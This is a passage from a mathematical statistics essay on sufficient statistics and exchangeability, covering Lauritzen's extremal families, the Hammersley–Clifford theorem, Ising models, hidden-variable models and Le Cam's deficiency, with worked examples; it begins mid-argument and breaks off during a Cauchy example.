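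4. So ln p(x) is a constant plus a multiple of x², which makes p a normal density with mean zero.

The unknown variance is the parameter, and Σx² is sufficient. Bernardo and Smith show that if the symmetry applies only to rotations around the sample mean, an exchangeable sequence is a mixture of normal distributions with unknown mean and variance, and Σx and Σx² are jointly sufficient.

This reverses the argument about replacement samples at the start, where the normal distribution made all the points on a sphere equally likely. Here we assume equal likelihood and derive the normal distribution from it, but only for long sequences. If four readings sum to 12, their squares sum to 50, and all points on their sphere are equally likely, the first reading is uniformly distributed between −0.24 and 6.24. Its distribution approaches a normal one only if we add readings while keeping the mean and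 variance the same.

### Transitions and Markov chains

The order of the data sometimes matters, as in a record of dry days (0) and wet days (1). We might still judge two records equally likely if they start with the same kind of day and have the same number of each type of transition. The record 001101 has one transition from dry to dry, two from dry to wet, one from wet to dry and one from wet to wet. Three other records starting with 0 have the same counts: 001011, 010011 and 011001. Under full exchangeability, all 20 records with three wet days out of six would be equally likely.

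This weaker symmetry is a form of partial exchangeability. Diaconis and Freedman proved, also in 1980, that if such a sequence is certain to keep returning to its first state, it is a mixture of Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The first state and the transition counts are then sufficient. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000) credit de Finetti with a related version from 1959. If we list the states that came after each state, 001101 gives 0, 1, 1 after a dry day and 1, 0 after a wet one. The symmetry then consists of reordering each list separately.

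The condition about returning is necessary. A record that always has three dry days and then wet days forever has the symmetry, because its transition counts determine it. But it is not a mixture of Markov chains, since in a chain the probability of rain tomorrow depends only on today's weather, not on how many dry days have passed.

We can shorten the summary by counting only some transitions. Lauritzen (1984), in *Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, describes the case where the summary is the first state, the last state and the sum of some function t(x, y) over the steps. The chains that keep returning then have transition probabilities

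P(y | x) = e(y) · exp(θ · t(x, y)) / (e(x) · φ(θ))

where e and φ are an eigenvector and an eigenvalue of the matrix with entries exp(θ · t(x, y)). Lauritzen did not know of a clear proof, but the formula has the same form as the one that Wentworth's lemma gives for time-symmetric chains, with u = −ln e. For example, if t counts the wet days that follow wet days and θ = ln 2, a wet day follows a dry day with probability 0.62 and a wet day with probability 0.76.

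### Lauritzen's extremal families

Lauritzen turned these results into a general method. For each sample size, we choose a statistic and the distribution of the data given its value. The choices must be consistent, so that the rule for n + 1 readings implies the rule for n. The distributions of infinite sequences that obey these rules form a convex set, because a mixture of any two also obeys them. Its extreme points, like the corners of a triangle, are the members that are not mixtures of others. Lauritzen takes these as the model and calls them the extremal family.

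Every distribution in the set can be written as a mixture of extreme points in exactly one way. A distribution is extreme if and only if a single infinite sequence of data is always enough to identify it. The parameter is then a limit of the statistic. For drawing pins, the extreme points are the distributions in which the tosses are independent with a fixed θ.

The table lists some cases in which, given the statistic, all possible samples are equally likely.

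| Data | Statistic | Extreme points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Sum | Independent tosses with a fixed bias |
| Real numbers | Σx² | Normal, mean zero |
| Real numbers | Σx and Σx² | Normal |
| Positive numbers | Sum | Exponential |
| 0, 1, 2, … | Sum | Geometric |
| 1, 2, 3, … | Maximum | Uniform from 1 to N |

The rule for the data given the statistic matters as much as the statistic itself. Suppose a switchboard received two calls in two hours. If the three possible splits (2 and 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 2) are equally likely, extending this rule to all totals and any number of hours gives the geometric distribution. If each call is equally likely to fall in either hour, the splits have probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the same extension gives the Poisson distribution. Diaconis thought one of Lauritzen's main contributions was to allow rules in which the samples are not equally likely. Lauritzen replied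 that he had introduced them for convenience and was not convinced they were really needed.

### When the extreme points are exponential

Lauritzen (1980), in *Examples of Extreme Point Models in Statistics*, gives the answer for independent repetitions of a discrete observation. Suppose each observation x contributes t(x) to the statistic, and we combine the contributions by some rule ⊕ in which neither order nor grouping matters. Suppose also that, given the statistic, the probability of a sample is proportional to a product of fixed weights a(x). The model then consists of independent observations with

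p(x) = a(x) · E(t(x)) / Z

where E is never negative and satisfies E(s ⊕ t) = E(s) · E(t). If ⊕ is ordinary addition, E is an exponential function and we get exactly the exponential families, along with their limits.

If ⊕ means taking the larger of two numbers, the equation has different solutions. Setting s = t gives E(t) = E(t)², so E(t) is always 0 or 1. If E(t) = 1 and s < t, then E(t) = E(s) · E(t), so E(s) = 1. E is therefore 1 up to some limit N and 0 above it, and with equal weights p is uniform from 1 to N. The classical theorem has to exclude this family because its range depends on N, but in Lauritzen's theory it arises in the same way as the Poisson.

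The rule ⊕ can also merge lists, so that the statistic is the sorted sample. The extreme points are then all possible distributions of independent observations. The theory therefore isn't limited to short summaries. It needs no smoothness condition because we specify the statistic instead of counting its components.

Conversely, a family can have exponential form at every sample size without being extremal. Suppose the nth toss in a series of independent tosses lands heads with odds πₙe^θ, where the πₙ are known. The number of heads is sufficient for θ at every sample size, but the family is extremal only if the sum of πₙ/(1 + πₙ)² is infinite. The sum is finite when πₙ = 1/n². If θ = 0, we would expect only about 1.08 heads in the infinite sequence, so we could never determine θ.

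Søren Johansen, commenting on Lauritzen's 1984 paper, pointed out that a parameter can matter even if the data never determine it. Suppose the nth reading is β/n plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. The standard error of β never falls below about 0.78σ, however many readings we take, so a strict use of extremal families would remove β from the problem. But β might be a physical constant that other experiments can measure. Lauritzen answered that we should suspect the design of the experiment in such cases.

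The method is more persuasive when the parameter has no meaning outside the model. The statistician Philip Dawid considered a series of normal readings in which every pair has the same positive correlation ρ. Each reading is then a shared random amount Y plus independent noise. A single series reveals Y and the noise variance but nothing about ρ, and the maximum likelihood estimate of ρ is always zero. The extremal family drops ρ and treats Y as an unknown mean.

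### Is symmetry more basic?

Dawid thought that one could obtain probability distributions "out of thin air by invoking ideas of symmetry alone". Lauritzen wrote, more cautiously, that starting from symmetry and starting from sufficiency are almost equivalent mathematically, because every sufficient statistic has a group of transformations that preserve it, and every group of transformations has a statistic that contains everything the group preserves. The two approaches differ in which is easier to understand.

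He compared two models for a table in which each row is a question, each column is a person and each entry is 1 for a correct answer. In the first, reordering the rows or the columns doesn't change the probability. This symmetry is easy to grasp, but its statistic is the whole table up to reordering. For ten questions and ten people, this statistic has at least 10¹⁷ possible values, compared with 101 for a hundred exchangeable tosses. The second is the Rasch model, which psychologists use to analyse tests. Its sufficient statistics are simply the row and column totals, but the symmetry behind them is obscure.

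Symmetry alone does not answer Soares's question. The summary gets shorter as more transformations preserve the probability, but when only reordering does, the summary often retains too much information. We still need a reason to expect larger symmetries. Physics sometimes provides one, such as the equal probability of joint states from which the Boltzmann distribution is derived.

### Inference that ignores the order of the data

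The essay *KPD is a weak obstruction* tries to use symmetry to get around the classical theorem. By de Finetti's theorem, assuming independent readings with an unknown parameter is the same as assuming infinite exchangeability. The essay assumes instead that reordering the data doesn't change the summary, and so doesn't change the posterior probability of some proposition, though it may change the probability of the data themselves. In the comments, the essay's author gives an example where even this assumption fails, since we can't shuffle the pixels of a photograph and still tell whether it shows a cat.

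The essay summarizes the data by its power sums (the count, the sum, the sum of squares and so on) up to some power m. Like the sums in an exponential family, these add across samples, so we can update without keeping the data. The essay concludes that this method is as powerful as a conjugate prior "apparently without any restrictions on model family".

Keeping only the first m power sums assumes a small summary, and it also restricts the family severely. Suppose the readings are independent given θ, the classical theorem's conditions hold, and these sums are sufficient for some n > m readings. By the chain rule, the slopes of the single-reading log-likelihood ratio at the n readings lie on one polynomial of degree at most m − 1. This holds wherever the readings are, so the ratio is a polynomial in x of degree at most m. The family is therefore exponential, with powers of x as its statistics.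 For Cauchy readings, keeping only these sums gives the wrong posterior. With m = 2, for example, {1, 2, 3, 6} and {0, 3, 4, 5} get the same posterior because their sums and sums of squares match.

Dropping independence does not lead far from exponential families if the sequence can continue indefinitely. Suppose the readings are whole numbers and, at every length, all samples with the same power sums up to m are equally likely. Lauritzen showed that every distribution with this property is a mixture of exponential families and their limits, so the readings can depend on one another only through an unknown parameter.

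### Models built from f-divergences

The essay's second construction is meant to produce models without independence. It fixes the averages of the statistics T and chooses the distribution closest to a reference distribution q, as measured by an f-divergence. The result is

p(D | λ) = q(D) · F(λ · T(D))

where F depends on the divergence. Relative entropy makes F exponential, and other choices give other functions, including the power laws of Tsallis's entropies. By the factorization theorem, T is sufficient for λ in every case.

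The essay's example is a sheet of graphene made from carbon-12 and carbon-14. Measurements of area and mass show that a quarter of the atoms are carbon-12, so a hexagon of six atoms contains 1.5 carbon-12 atoms on average. The table compares three answers to how many of the six are carbon-12, all with q uniform. The second uses F(z) = 1/z up to a rescaling, and the third comes from a divergence related to Bose–Einstein statistics.

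| Carbon-12 atoms | Relative entropy | Reciprocal | Bose–Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.178 | 0.402 | 0.338 |
| 1 | 0.356 | 0.138 | 0.195 |
| 2 | 0.297 | 0.177 | 0.214 |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Only relative entropy makes the atoms independent. Under the reciprocal model, if one atom is carbon-12, any other is carbon-12 with probability 41 per cent instead of 25. The essay suggests that neutron scattering might distinguish the models.

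The models are not consistent when we add atoms. In the reciprocal model, a particular arrangement of n atoms with k of carbon-12 has probability 1/(2ⁿ(a + bk)). Take the model for n + 1 atoms and add up the two possibilities for the last one. With u = a + b(k + ½), the result is

1 / (2ⁿ(u − b²/4u))

This has the original form only if u − b²/4u is linear in k, which requires b = 0 and makes all arrangements equally likely. So the probability that six given atoms are all carbon-14 depends on how many others we include. It is 0.40 in the model for six atoms and 0.46 in the model for twelve with the same average share. As the number of atoms grows, the model approaches a 50% chance that all are carbon-14 and a 50% chance that about half are. Under relative entropy, the probability for six atoms is 0.178 however many others we include.

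We can extend the six-atom models consistently in another way, because both are mixtures of independent atoms. For the reciprocal model this follows from

1/(c + k) = ∫₀¹ tᶜ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ dt

with c = a/b. Each t corresponds to independent atoms with odds t of being carbon-12. The model therefore describes someone who thinks the atoms are independent but does not know the share of carbon-12, and who believes there is about a 30 per cent chance that it is below 1 per cent. The Bose–Einstein model is a mixture of the shares 0.41, 0.33, 0.26 and so on, down towards zero. In both cases the multipliers λ describe a prior for the share. If we kept adding atoms to one such sequence, we would learn the share but never λ, just as Dawid's series never reveals ρ.

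The essay also treats the sheet as a large collection of statistically identical hexagons. If the hexagons are independent, we can learn λ, but the total number of carbon-12 atoms is no longer sufficient for it. For example, a pair of hexagons with 0 and 2 carbon-12 atoms has the same total as a pair with 1 each. Under a model with b = 0, a particular arrangement of the first kind is as likely as one of the second, but under the fitted reciprocal model it is nine times as likely. We would have to record how many hexagons have each number of carbon-12 atoms, which takes six counts instead of one.

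In the comments, a reader asked what property of a real system would justify using one of these models, since many other distributions also have sufficient statistics. The author replied that power laws and symmetries weaker than independence are common in nature, and that f-divergences are the largest class of measures with certain desirable properties, such as never increasing when we coarsen the data. These are reasons to consider the whole class, but they do not determine F. In the graphene example, choosing F amounts to choosing a prior for the share of carbon-12, and the measurements of area and mass give no reason to prefer a prior with a 30 per cent chance of almost pure carbon-14.

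## What sparse interactions do and do not guarantee

Wentworth's generalized theorem assumes a short summary and uses sparsity to limit the number of exception variables. Whether sparsity also makes the summary short matters because that would answer part of Soares's objection. An older theorem about sparse graphs and a standard model of magnets show that sparsity restricts which variables can appear together in one term of the exponent, while the length of the summary depends mainly on whether the terms share parameters.

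### The Hammersley–Clifford theorem

Take a finite number of variables, each with finitely many possible values, and an undirected graph that links some of them. Suppose that every combination of values has positive probability. The Hammersley–Clifford theorem says that each variable is independent of the others given its neighbours if and only if

ln p(x) = constant + Σ_C φ_C(x_C)

The sum runs over the cliques C of the graph, including single variables and linked pairs. Each function φ_C, called a clique potential, depends only on the variables in C.

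Clifford, in *Markov Random Fields in Statistics*, recalls that he and John Hammersley proved the theorem in Berkeley in 1971, extending a result for two-valued variables on a square lattice. They never published the paper, and Julian Besag's much simpler proof appeared in 1974. Gill (2011), in *The Hammersley-Clifford theorem*, fits a proof onto one page:

1. Choose a reference value for each variable. For any set A of variables, let ψ_A be the log-probability of the state in which the variables in A keep their values and all others take their reference values.
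2. Define φ_A as an alternating sum of ψ_B over the subsets B of A. For a pair of variables, it is ψ₁₂ − ψ₁ − ψ₂ + ψ_∅.
3. Adding up φ_A over all sets A gives back ln p(x). This is true of any positive distribution.
4. Suppose A contains two variables without a link. The terms of φ_A then fall into groups of four. Each group is the logarithm of a ratio between two odds, namely the odds on one of these variables at two different values of the other, with everything else held constant. Independence makes the odds equal, so φ_A is zero and only the cliques remain.

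The proof needs the positivity condition because it takes the logarithm of every probability. Gandolfi and Lenarda (2016), in *A Note on Gibbs and Markov Random Fields with Constraints*, describe a 1974 counterexample by Moussouris. Four lamps in a ring go on one at a time in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and then off in the same order. At a random moment, the states 0000, 1000, 1100, 1110, 1111, 0111, 0011 and 0001 are equally likely. Lamps 2 and 4 together always determine one of the other two, so lamps 1 and 3 are independent given 2 and 4. Likewise, lamps 2 and 4 are independent given 1 and 3.

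But the probability is not a product of one factor per link. If it were, one of the four factors for 0110 would have to be zero, because that state never occurs. None of them can be zero, because each linked pair of lamps has the same values in some state that does occur. Lamps 1 and 2 show 0 and 1 in 0111, lamps 2 and 3 are both on in 1111, lamps 3 and 4 show 1 and 0 in 1110, and lamps 4 and 1 are both off in 0000.

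Gandolfi and Lenarda object that the lamps have no real interaction, since we get the same distribution by taking four independent fair lamps and forbidding eight states. They then construct a distribution for which forbidding states is not enough. Lamps 3 and 4 always match, which leaves eight allowed states. The state 1111 has probability 2/9, and the other seven have probability 1/9 each. The common range plays a similar role in the classical theorem.

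### From cliques to an exponential family

If the distribution depends on a parameter θ, the theorem applies at each value of θ. A potential on k variables, each with c possible values, is a table with at most (c − 1)ᵏ free entries. This gives an exponential family with one group of statistics per clique. If the variables take the values +1 and −1, each group contains a single statistic, the product of the values in the clique.

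*Stratified Exponential Families* (Geiger, Heckerman and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of four two-valued variables linked in a ring. An unrestricted distribution over their 16 joint states needs 15 terms. The ring's independence conditions impose eight linear equations on the natural parameters of these terms. Seven of the equations are linearly independent, so eight terms remain, one for each variable and one for each link.

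For variables that can take any real value, each potential is a function instead of a finite table, and it may need infinitely many terms. Independent Cauchy readings have no short summary, even though their graph is the sparsest possible, with no links and only one variable in each potential.

### Counting on a grid

Now take a 100 by 100 grid of spins, each +1 or −1, with links between horizontal and vertical neighbours. The grid has 2 × 100 × 99 = 19,800 links. No three spins are all neighbours of one another, so every positive distribution with this graph has the form

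p(x) = exp(Σ Bᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ) / Z

where the second sum runs over the links. This is the Ising model, which physicists use for magnets. The field Bᵢ pushes a single spin up or down, and the coupling βᵢⱼ makes two neighbours tend to agree or disagree. Because spins are discrete, we measure the length of the summary by the number of terms in the exponent.

If all the spins have the same field B and all the links have the same coupling β, the exponent is BΣxᵢ + βΣxᵢxⱼ, where the second sum is over linked pairs. The two sums are then sufficient for B and β, so two numbers can replace 10,000 spins when estimating them.

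If every spin has its own field and every link its own coupling, the exponent has 10,000 + 19,800 = 29,800 terms. *Inverse statistical problems* (2017) derives the corresponding summary for independent samples: the average of each spin and the average product of the two spins on each link. For one grid, this summary is longer than the list of 10,000 spins. It starts to save space with three grids, and for a thousand grids it replaces ten million spins with 29,800 averages.

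The table shows how many couplings the model has under different assumptions.

| Coupling between two spins | Any two spins can interact | Only neighbours interact |
|---|---|---|
| Different for every pair | 49,995,000 | 19,800 |
| Depends only on their relative position | 19,800 | 2 |
| The same for every pair | 1 | 1 |

Sparsity makes a large difference in the top two rows because it limits how many kinds of term there are. If the same rule holds everywhere on the grid, spins that can interact at any distance need a coupling for every displacement, whereas a local rule needs only one horizontal and one vertical coupling. But if every link has its own coupling, even the sparse model needs a summary that grows with the grid. Sparsity also makes no difference to the size of the summary when all links share one coupling.

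Independent samples from one distribution also share parameters. *Learning Ising models from one or multiple samples* (2020) points out that several samples of a small network are equivalent to one sample of a large network made of disconnected copies with the same couplings. The classical theorem therefore assumes shared parameters by assuming that all observations follow the same distribution. If 10,000 independent normal readings had 10,000 different unknown means, the graph would have no links, but we would still have to keep every reading.

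Statisticians who have only one sample rely on the same assumption. *Joint estimation of parameters in Ising model* (2018) notes that n spins cannot determine a matrix of n² couplings, so the usual approach treats the matrix as known and estimates only its overall strength and a common field. *Joint Estimation in Potts Model* (2026) extends this to sites with more than two possible states, called colours. With three colours, the model has three parameters, and estimating them requires only the number of sites of each colour and the number of neighbouring pairs that share a colour.

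Parameters can be hard to estimate even when the sufficient statistic is short. When all pairs interact equally, the sum of the products is (M² − 10,000)/2, where M is the sum of the spins, so for a single grid M alone is sufficient. But maximum likelihood would require M and M² both to equal their expected values, which is impossible because M always has some variance, so one grid gives no maximum likelihood estimate of the two parameters. Even when the coupling strength is the only parameter, *Inference in Ising Models* (2015) proves that no method can reliably recover it on certain dense graphs at high temperature, however many spins there are. *Computational Implications of Reducing Data to Sufficient Statistics* (2014) shows that computing the fields from the sufficient statistics is intractable in general for models whose neighbours prefer opposite values.

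### A chain observed through noise

Shared parameters and sparse interactions together are still not enough if we cannot see all the variables. Consider a first-order autoregressive chain, in which each value is a multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise:

xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Let x₀ = 0 and let the noise be normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of the unknown coefficient φ is

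−½Σxₜ² + φΣxₜ₋₁xₜ − ½φ²Σxₜ₋₁²

The first sum does not involve φ, so the other two are sufficient for a chain of any length.

Suppose that instead of xₜ we see yₜ = xₜ + another independent normal error of variance 1. The graph is still sparse, since each xₜ has direct links only to xₜ₋₁, xₜ₊₁ and yₜ. If we could see the hidden chain as well, the same two sums would be enough. To find out what the n noisy readings need by themselves, expand their log-likelihood in powers of φ:

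1. The coefficient of φᵏ contains the sum of the products yₛyₛ₊ₖ, divided by 2ᵏ⁺¹. Its other terms involve only readings fewer than k steps apart.
2. Take the sample (1, 0, …, 0). There the coefficient of φᵏ has slope 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ with respect to yₖ₊₁ and slope zero with respect to every later reading.
3. The coefficients of φ, φ², …, φⁿ⁻¹ therefore have linearly independent slopes at this sample.
4. By the rank argument in the classical proof, every smooth sufficient statistic has at least n − 1 components.

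A sufficient statistic for a hundred noisy readings needs at least 99 numbers. If φ were known, the Kalman filter could track the hidden value with one running estimate, because the estimate's variance does not depend on the data. With φ unknown, we would need a separate running estimate for each possible φ. But most of the 99 numbers matter very little. At φ = ½, the product of two readings ten steps apart has a coefficient of less than one millionth in the log-likelihood.

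### Hidden variables in general

*Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* describes a class of problems that belong to the exponential family only when the hidden values are known. When they are unknown, the sufficient statistics can be much larger. Suppose a disease affects the chances of 20 yes-or-no symptoms, which are independent given whether the patient has the disease. The model has 41 parameters: the frequency of the disease, and the probability of each symptom with and without it. If doctors record the disease, 41 counts are sufficient for any number of patients.

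If they record only the symptoms, the log-probability of a pattern x is a constant, plus single-symptom terms, plus ln(1 + exp(c + d·x)), where c and the list d depend on the parameters. Differentiating this last part with respect to several entries of d produces the product of the corresponding symptoms, so every product appears in the exponent. The family then has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 terms, as many as if we had assumed nothing about the symptoms, so we can discard only the order of the patients.

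Geiger and colleagues sort graphical models by the shape of the set of natural parameters that they allow:

- In a linear exponential family, the parameters fill an open region of a flat space. Undirected graphs without hidden variables are of this kind.
- In a curved exponential family, they form a smooth curved surface inside a larger flat space. Causal graphs without hidden variables belong here. In the autoregressive chain, for example, the natural parameters φ and −φ²/2 trace a parabola.
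- In a stratified exponential family, they form a finite number of smooth pieces of different dimensions. Graphs with hidden variables usually need this class.

For causal graphs, the curvature comes from independence conditions that are not linear in the natural parameters. Suppose two streams A and B flow into a river C, and all three flows are normally distributed. The natural parameters include the entries t of the precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix). The flows in A and B are independent if t_AB · t_CC = t_AC · t_BC, which is quadratic in those entries.

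Hidden variables can create points where the surface has no well-defined tangent plane. With four symptoms, the disease model has nine parameters. At the point where every symptom has probability one half whether or not the patient is ill, Geiger and colleagues find ten independent tangent directions, one more than a smooth nine-dimensional surface can have. Statisticians can choose between models with the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for each parameter, but its usual justifications cover linear and curved families, not these hidden-variable models. If the observations are real numbers, hidden variables can produce models that are not even stratified exponential families, such as mixtures of normal distributions.

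In both examples the graph is sparse only if it includes the hidden variables. Any two symptoms are still dependent given the other symptoms, and the same is true of the noisy readings. Among the observed variables alone, every variable is in every other's Markov blanket, so the generalized theorem allows all of them to be exceptions.

### One part of a larger system

When we observe only part of a system, the rest is a hidden variable. Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011), in *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, ask when an exponential family for dependent data remains the same family, with the same parameters, on a subset of the data. They call such a family projective.

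They show that the family is projective if and only if the amounts by which new observations can increase the statistics, and the number of ways to get each increase, do not depend on the data we already have. Summing over the unobserved data y gives the probability of the observed part x as its own exponential form times a factor proportional to Σ exp(θ · increase), where the sum runs over all possible y. For the family to stay the same, this factor must not depend on x at any θ. As a function of θ, the factor determines how many y produce each increase, so those numbers must be the same for every x.

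A chain of spins with a common coupling and no field meets this condition. Whatever the earlier spins are, a new spin at the end adds +1 to the sum of neighbour products for one of its two values and −1 for the other. The first ten spins of a chain of a million therefore follow the same model as a chain of ten. A common field breaks the condition because it adds a second statistic, the sum of the spins, and the possible changes in the pair then depend on the last spin. If the last spin is up, the new spin changes the two statistics by (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and if it is down, by (1, −1) or (−1, 1).

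The two-dimensional grid fails even without a field. A corner spin has two neighbours, and it adds +2 or −2 to the sum of products when they agree and zero when they disagree. Summing over the corner spin leaves a direct coupling of ½ ln cosh 2β between its neighbours, although the grid has no link between them. With β = ½, this coupling is about 0.22.

For a square patch cut out of a larger grid, such extra interactions involve only the spins along the patch's edge. In a 10 by 10 patch, the probability is the usual exponential form times some function of B, β and the 36 edge spins, so the two sums and the edge spins are together sufficient. For a 100 by 100 patch, that makes 2 + 396 = 398 numbers, compared with two when the same 10,000 spins are the whole system. The summary grows with the length of the edge, although it is still much shorter than the data. We can keep the original two parameters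 if we also observe the spins just outside the patch. Given those spins, the patch follows an Ising model with the same B and β, and the sum of products includes the links across the edge.

Shalizi and Rinaldo focused mainly on social networks, where statisticians often fit a model to a sample of people and apply its parameters to the whole population. Many of these models count triangles, which are groups of three people who all know one another. If someone joins three people who don't know one another, no new triangle is possible, but if the three all know one another, the newcomer can add none, one or three. A model with triangle counts is therefore not projective. Models in which ties between different pairs of people are independent are projective, but Shalizi and Rinaldo call them "sociologically extremely implausible".

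They also interpret the result physically. Two systems that exchange energy are in equilibrium when they have the same temperature, which is a natural parameter. Using one temperature for a system and all its parts assumes a projective family, which requires that the energy added by the rest of the system cannot be predicted from the part. Interactions across a boundary generally violate this requirement, but their share falls as the part grows. Edge spins make up 36 per cent of a 10 by 10 patch, 4 per cent of a 100 by 100 patch and 0.4 per cent of a 1,000 by 1,000 patch.

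Models that specify each variable given earlier ones on a causal graph avoid the problem when we drop variables that no remaining variable depends on, because the distribution of the others stays the same. A model of the two streams and the river is unaffected if we leave out the lake and its outlet. But if we leave out the river, the streams or the lake may no longer fit the same kind of model. The missing variables are upstream of the observed ones when, for example, someone watches a gear from across a room and sees light that left its surface but none of the atoms inside.

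## Whether the result survives when summaries are only approximate

Both theorems assume a summary that loses no information, but every summary of a real system loses some. Wentworth does not expect this to matter much, because he considers the methods in his proof "smooth", meaning that small violations of the assumptions should produce only small violations of the conclusions. To check this, we have to measure how far a summary is from sufficient and how far a distribution is from exponential form. Statisticians have had a good measure of distance from sufficiency since the 1960s, and by that measure a single number can be almost sufficient for a family that is not exponential.

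### Comparing experiments

A statistical experiment consists of a set of possible observations and one probability distribution over them for each value of θ. Mariucci (2016), in *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models*, repeats an example from Lucien Le Cam and Grace Yang. A physicist who wants to know the half-life of carbon-14 can count how many atoms decay in two hours or measure how long a million decays take. These are two experiments about the same θ, and so are a data set and a summary of it.

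In 1951, David Blackwell proposed a way to compare experiments. One experiment is at least as informative as another if every decision rule based on the second has a counterpart based on the first whose average loss is no greater at any θ. Equivalently, a random procedure that does not use θ can turn observations from the first into observations from the second. A sufficient statistic is as informative as the full data because it can be used to draw a replacement sample with the same distribution as the original, without using θ.

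Many pairs of experiments fail the test in both directions. Suppose one fault detector never gives a false alarm but misses half of all faults, while another never misses a fault but gives a false alarm half the time when there is none. Neither can imitate the other. Le Cam's deficiency measures how close each can come:

δ(P, Q) = inf_K sup_θ ‖K P_θ − Q_θ‖

Here K runs over the random procedures, and the double bars stand for total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. (This is half the variation distance in the bounds for de Finetti's theorem.) The best way to imitate the second detector with the first is to sound an alarm whenever the first detects a fault and two thirds of the time when it doesn't. The alarm then sounds with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2 when there is no fault, and 5/6 instead of 1 when there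 is one. The deficiency is therefore 1/6, and by symmetry it is the same in the other direction.

The Le Cam distance between two experiments is the larger of their two deficiencies. We can always compute a summary from the data, so the distance between the summary and the data depends only on how well we can simulate the data from the summary.

### One toss instead of two

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either ¼ or ¾. We toss it twice but keep only the first result. We can imitate the number of heads in both tosses by randomizing. After a tail, we report no heads with probability 5/8 and one head otherwise. After a head, we report two heads with probability 5/8 and one head otherwise. If the probability of heads is ¼, we report zero, one and two heads with probabilities 15/32, 12/32 and 5/32. The true probabilities are 18/32, 12/32 and 2/32.

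| Number of heads | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two real tosses | 18/32 | 12/32 | 2/32 |
| Imitation from the first toss | 15/32 | 12/32 | 5/32 |

The total variation distance is 3/32 for either coin. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the deficiency of the first toss relative to both tosses is at most 3/32.

A decision problem shows that no procedure can do better. We either guess which coin it is or decline to answer. The loss is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and ¼ for declining. With both tosses, we can answer when they agree and decline when they differ. We are then wrong with probability 1/16 and decline with probability 6/16, so the expected loss is 5/32 for either coin. With only the first toss, the best answer is wrong a quarter of the time and declining also has a loss of ¼, so every rule has an expected loss of at least 8/32 on average over the two coins,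 which is 3/32 more.

If we have to guess, seeing both tosses is no better than seeing one, because we are wrong a quarter of the time either way. A summary can therefore be as good as the full data for one task and worse for another, which is why deficiency is defined over all tasks.

### What a small deficiency guarantees

The example is a case of a theorem of Le Cam's. If a summary has deficiency ε relative to the data and losses lie between 0 and 1, then for every rule that uses the data, there is a rule that uses only the summary and has average loss at most ε greater at every θ. Conversely, if this holds for every such decision problem, the deficiency is at most ε. *On Experiments* (2025) notes that Le Cam originally defined deficiency to make sufficiency quantitative.

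To use the guarantee, we simulate a data set from the summary and apply the original rule to it. According to *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025), a useful certificate for an approximate computation should include both a procedure that people can carry out and an error bound that holds for every θ. When we summarize a summary, the total error is at most the sum of the two errors. For example, if the first summary has deficiency 0.02 relative to the data and the second has deficiency 0.03 relative to the first, the second has deficiency at most 0.05 relative to the data, as *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains.

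The theorem does not cover unbounded losses such as squared error, because a rare failure of the simulation could produce a very large loss. Fisher information, the usual measure of how precisely data can locate a parameter, cannot replace deficiency. Pollard (2011), in *A note on insufficiency and the preservation of Fisher information*, discusses a mixture model in which a statistic keeps all the Fisher information but is not sufficient.

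### Local asymptotic normality

Le Cam also explained why short summaries work so well in large samples. Let s(x) be the score, which is the slope of the log-density ln p(x | θ) with respect to θ at some reference value θ₀. The Fisher information I is the variance of the score for one reading. Consider values of θ near θ₀ by writing θ = θ₀ + h/√n, and expand the log-likelihood ratio in powers of h:

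ln p(data | θ) − ln p(data | θ₀) ≈ (h/√n) Σs(xᵢ) + (h²/2n) Σs′(xᵢ)

Here s′ is the slope of the score with respect to θ. The average of s′ over many readings is close to −I, and later terms in the expansion shrink as n grows. So the log-likelihood ratio is approximately

hΔ − ½Ih², where Δ = Σs(xᵢ)/√n

This is exactly the log-likelihood ratio for a single reading Δ/I from a normal distribution with centre h and variance 1/I. Statisticians call this property local asymptotic normality. Within a window around θ₀ whose width is a few multiples of 1/√n, any regular model has nearly exponential form, and Δ is a sum of one term per reading. The whole conclusion of the classical theorem therefore holds approximately inside this window, even for families that are not exponential.

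Outside exponential families, *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics* (Hayashi and Tan, 2016) relies on a second property, local asymptotic sufficiency. If we keep only the maximum likelihood estimate and draw a new sample from the distribution of the data given that estimate at θ₀, the new sample has nearly the same distribution as the original for every θ in the window. Hayashi and Tan note that weak smoothness conditions are enough for both properties.

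However, an estimator can be approximately normal without being nearly sufficient. *Asymptotic inference in a stationary quantum time series* (2025) proves that if an estimator is approximately normal uniformly in θ, one can simulate a normal observation from the data with a deficiency that tends to zero. The proof adds a little random noise to the estimator to smooth its distribution. Approximate sufficiency instead requires simulating the data from the normal observation. For example, the median of a Cauchy sample is approximately normal, but it loses about 19 per cent of the information in the sample, however large the sample is.

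The approximation can also require many readings to become accurate. Gupta, Price and colleagues (2022), in *Finite-Sample Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Location*, point out that the limiting variance 1/(nI) need not hold at a finite sample size, and they replace the Fisher information I with that of a smoothed density. For example, if the density of normal noise with standard deviation 1 has a ripple 10 per cent high that repeats every 0.006 units, the Fisher information rises from 1 to about 5,000. The formula then gives a standard deviation of 0.0014 for an estimate from 100 readings. But the ripple is barely detectable with so few readings, and the actual standard deviation is about 0.1.

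### A hundred Cauchy readings

For a Cauchy distribution of width 1, the Fisher information is ½ per reading. With 100 readings the maximum likelihood estimate of the centre therefore has a standard deviation of about 1/√50 = 0.14. Exact sufficiency requires all 100 readings, but we can bound what is lost by keeping only the estimate:

1. Simulate 100 new Cauchy readings with centre zero.
2. Shift them all by the same amount so that their maximum likelihood estimate equals the stored one.

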